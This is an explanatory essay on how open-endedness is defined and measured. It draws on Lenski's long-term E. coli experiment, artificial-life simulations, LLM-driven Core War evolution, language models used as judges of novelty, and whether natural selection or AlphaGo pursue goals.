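Researchers still disagree about how to measure open-endedness. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that some measures make sense only in a particular artificial world. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) says that no rigorous definition exists yet, and proposes one that requires a learner to keep acquiring useful information about its environment. *TerraLingua* (2026) points out that most definitions make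 researchers choose in advance what to measure, but nobody can fully anticipate the kinds of novelty an open-ended system will produce. For example, someone who tracked only the size and speed of animals would have missed the origin of language.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The biologist Richard Lenski began a laboratory experiment on natural selection in 1988 with twelve almost identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Every day, researchers move 1 percent of each population into a flask of fresh medium, where the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations before the glucose they feed on runs out. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples, which they can later revive to compete against their descendants. Barrick (2025) reports in *Return of the coli* that the laboratory had just frozen the samples from generation 82,500.

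The bacteria improved quickly at first and then more slowly. To find out whether they were approaching a limit, Michael Wiser and colleagues fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. Fitness $w$ is the growth rate of the evolved bacteria in competition with their ancestor, divided by the ancestor's, and $t$ is the number of generations:

$$w = 1 + \frac{0.7007\,t}{t + 4431} \qquad\qquad w = (0.00515\,t + 1)^{0.0950}.$$

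Fitness can never exceed about 1.70 on the first curve but has no ceiling on the second. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) then compared the curves with new measurements of nine populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the bacteria's fitness rose by 5.1 percent, while the curve with a ceiling predicted a gain of 1.3 percent and the curve without one predicted 3.9 percent.

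A curve without a ceiling can still become almost flat. On this curve, fitness reaches 1.5 after about 14,000 generations and 2 after about 286,000, which would take the laboratory 118 years. Reaching 3 would take 20 million generations, or more than 8,000 years. Lenski and colleagues conclude only that adaptation can continue indefinitely "or at least for a long time", because no finite experiment can rule out a ceiling above the fitness measured so far. *The stagnation paradox* adds that higher fitness here means success in competition. When grown alone, the evolved populations yield fewer cells than their ancestor, partly because each cell is larger.

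A rising score doesn't require new kinds of ability, as Chaitin found with programs that name ever larger numbers. The best evidence that the flasks also produced something new came in 2003, after about 31,000 generations, when one flask became visibly cloudier because some of its bacteria had begun to feed on citrate (Mauger, 2025, *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU*). The medium contains citrate, but *E. coli* normally can't eat it when oxygen is present.

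The innovation depended on earlier evolution in the flask. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* explains that bacteria there had already adapted to feed on acetate, a by-product of other cells. That adaptation seems to have made access to citrate slightly beneficial instead of harmful. Large improvements had also become rare by then, so the first, weak citrate users had time to improve before fitter rivals could displace them. The citrate users in turn released substances that other bacteria in the flask evolved to eat.

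Such innovations were rare, however. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* reports that none of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability to use citrate after 70,000 generations. When Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues later selected bacteria specifically for growth on citrate, they obtained 46 separate citrate-using mutants within 12 to 100 generations. Selecting for a known goal was hundreds of times faster in this case. Lenski replied that his experiment was never designed to produce citrate users. Both sides can cite the comparison, because Van Hofwegen's team was faster but knew what to look for, while Lenski's bacteria evolved the trait without anyone choosing it as a goal.

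People designed much of Lenski's experiment. He chose a strain that doesn't exchange genes and kept glucose scarce, partly to discourage interactions between different types of bacteria. The medium contained citrate because its recipe came from earlier work with penicillin. But nobody chose which bacteria would survive the daily transfer, so this was natural selection in an artificial environment. The bacteria also changed that environment each day by releasing acetate. Natural selection has continued for decades under these simple conditions, though it has mostly refined existing traits.

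### Worlds made of programs

Computer scientists have built worlds where programs reproduce and compete. In Tierra, self-copying programs competed for processor time, and parasites appeared that reproduced by using other programs' code. In Avida, each program had its own memory and received extra computing time for solving logic problems, and programs evolved that could solve them. In Geb, neural networks controlled simulated organisms.

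Taylor (2015) reports in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* that most artificial worlds settle rather quickly into a state where nothing qualitatively new appears, and that none has produced novelty so interesting that its researcher was unwilling to switch it off. Yet in 2006 Alastair Channon had reported "unbounded evolutionary dynamics" in Geb, using statistics like those Bedau proposed. A world can therefore pass the statistical test without producing novelty that holds researchers' interest.

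Tierra is awkward evidence for anyone who blames settling on goals. Its programs had to reproduce to persist, but no score told them what to become, and the world settled anyway. Taylor concludes from sixty years of such research that variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction are not enough. He thinks open-ended evolution needs five things:

1. Individuals robust enough to survive until they reproduce.
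2. A medium that allows practically unlimited kinds of individuals and interactions.
3. Individuals that can produce offspring more complex than themselves.
4. Mutations that often lead from one workable individual to another.
5. A continuing pressure to change.

Tierra and Avida met the first requirement partly by compromising on the second and fifth. Their designers kept programs from destroying one another by preventing them from overwriting each other's memory. This allowed evolution to last longer but also left the programs relatively isolated, with fewer ways to interact and less pressure to keep adapting.

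Too little computation could be another cause. If the population in Lenski's citrate flask stayed near its original size of up to 500 million cells, it produced about two trillion new cells before the citrate users appeared. By comparison, a failed run in the hard maze tested 250,000 robots. Even after earlier mutations had made it more likely, the change that let the bacteria use citrate happened only about once in a trillion cell divisions, so a search with a few million candidates would almost certainly have missed it.

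But more computation can't keep a search producing new things once it has exhausted the possibilities its environment allows. Hughes and colleagues expect that AdA would almost certainly stop being open-ended if its developers trained it with ten times as much computation and changed nothing else. To stay open-ended, it would also need a richer set of tasks and a larger network. They expect POET, which generates obstacle courses for simulated walkers, to level off once its walkers can cross every course it can generate.

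### Programs that keep facing new opponents

If settling comes from a lack of pressure, constantly changing opponents might prevent it. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. The title refers to the biological hypothesis that organisms must keep evolving just to keep up with their rivals.

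A language model wrote the warriors and proposed changes to them, and MAP-Elites kept different kinds of warriors within each round. Each round had to produce a warrior that could beat all the previous champions. Warriors evolved against a single opponent defeated or tied with 28 percent of human-written warriors on average. As the list of champions grew over successive rounds, warriors did better against opponents they had not evolved against, and one of the best defeated or tied with about 85 percent of the human-written warriors.

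However, winners from separate runs also came to behave more alike, while their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues ran the process 96 times from different starting warriors and measured each winner's behaviour by its results against 317 human-written warriors. The convergence was weak and showed only when they pooled many runs. They compare it with the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects.

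The measure may account for some of this convergence. If two warriors beat nearly everyone, their lists of results will look similar even if they win by different methods. Change also slowed within each run, which Kumar and colleagues partly expected because old champions never adapted. In nature, old rivals keep evolving. The newest champion's share of the opposition also fell, from half in round 2 to a tenth in round 10. The experiment shows that changing opponents can produce more capable programs, but these limits make it a weak test of whether they can produce endless variety.

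### Letting a model judge what is interesting

Novelty search needs someone to decide which differences count, and a person can't inspect millions of candidates. Language models have learned from much of what people have written about what interests them, so some researchers use a model as the judge. In OMNI-EPIC, which Maxence Faldor and colleagues introduced in 2024, a language model invents tasks for a simulated robot and writes the code for them. A model also judges whether each task is interesting compared with earlier ones.

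Kumar and other colleagues had a similar idea in 2024, using models that interpret images to search through artificial worlds. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) builds on their work. At each stage, a model proposes a new target in words, starting from a phrase such as "an extraterrestrial life", and the search adjusts a simulation to match it. The results jumped between quite distinct patterns. Such jumps are useful for producing novelty, but the study notes that they may be a drawback when each stage should build on the last. Natural selection can't make them, because every organism inherits most of its form from its parents.

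*TerraLingua* objects that prompting a model to look for novelty gives the search an explicit agenda. If so, designers have made human taste the goal of a search that was meant to have none. *TerraLingua* instead puts language-model agents in a shared world and sets them no objectives, but human taste can still enter through the agents because they learned from human text.

Whether a judge of interest counts as a goal depends on what "goal" means. Lehman and Stanley objected to scores that reward resemblance to a final result, and a judge of interest doesn't need a target. Its verdicts can also change as the archive fills, because an idea is no longer new once the archive contains it. Picbreeder's visitors judged images in much this way, and they reached an image of a skull that a search for skulls could not reach. In this sense, designers can use goal-free search as a tool even when people,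 or models of people, decide what to keep.

But a judge can still discard stepping stones that it has no reason to value. A model that had learned only from steam engineers, for example, might dismiss a spark jumping between two wires as a toy. Picbreeder's many visitors had different tastes, whereas one model applies similar preferences throughout a search. Models from rival companies often favour similar answers too.

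People's tastes also change in response to what they discover, while a model's weights stay fixed until someone retrains it. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed collection of data can't keep surprising an observer who has learned to predict that data. The same limit seems to apply to the model's taste, though its judgements can also draw on new discoveries in its prompt. Developers could retrain the model on what the search finds, but the old version would already have chosen which findings were kept for training.

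A search needs some human influence if people are to use its results. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended search through all of mathematics or all proteins could end up producing obscure theorems and useless proteins. A designer who wants medicines has good reason to accept a narrower search, but can't then claim that it would find everything a search without human taste would find.

### Whether reproduction is a goal

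Yudkowsky's account suggests that natural selection has a fixed criterion, reproduction. New forms of life have kept evolving under that same criterion for billions of years, so a fixed criterion can't by itself prevent novelty.

Natural selection does have a criterion, reproduction, but unlike a designer's usual objective, it doesn't specify what form the result should take. Oak trees, tapeworms and bacteria all meet it in different ways, whereas a score for resemblance to a skull describes a single picture. What it takes to reproduce also changes as other organisms evolve.

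Designers can use criteria of this kind too. The Go program AlphaGo had one fixed aim, to win, and improved by playing against itself. Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended for human observers because it kept finding strategies that beat people who had studied its earlier ones. A designed search with a goal therefore need not settle quickly, although everything new that AlphaGo found was confined to one board game.

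AlphaGo's limits suggest that the world a search runs in matters as much as its criterion. Taylor points out that some of the most remarkable events in evolution gave organisms new ways to sense and affect their surroundings, and that physics and chemistry offer an enormous number of effects to exploit. The oscillator that turned into a radio is a small engineering example. It could detect radio waves because it was a physical circuit in a real room, and a simulation that left out radio waves could not have produced it. So designers might get more novelty by connecting a search to laboratories and machines than by removing its goal.

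People are still inventing new things, and Hughes and colleagues treat human technology as open-ended. Individual researchers have goals and usually stop when they reach them. But other people then use the results for their own purposes, so the process as a whole has no final target. Purposeful search can therefore keep producing new things, at least when many people have different purposes.

*Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025) simulates how a culture's technology might grow in this way. Open-ended growth appeared most readily when chance was prominent but weaker than the systematic influences, and when there were enough resources to find and adopt improvements. "Open-ended" here means only that a run reached one of the simulation's preset limits, either by lasting the full 10,000 generations or by passing a complexity of 10,000.

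Defenders of selection can reply that natural selection produced human inventors, and that companies and institutions also compete to survive. Human history therefore can't show what purposeful design would achieve without selection. That history also involves billions of people, so it is only indirect evidence about a single AI system.

A designed system that kept inventing would be hard to control. Hughes and colleagues say that such systems become increasingly unpredictable by design, and that nobody yet knows how to steer one effectively towards an objective while keeping it open-ended. People would also have to keep understanding what it made. If they couldn't, it would no longer be open-ended for them under the learnability condition, even if a more capable observer could still learn from its output.
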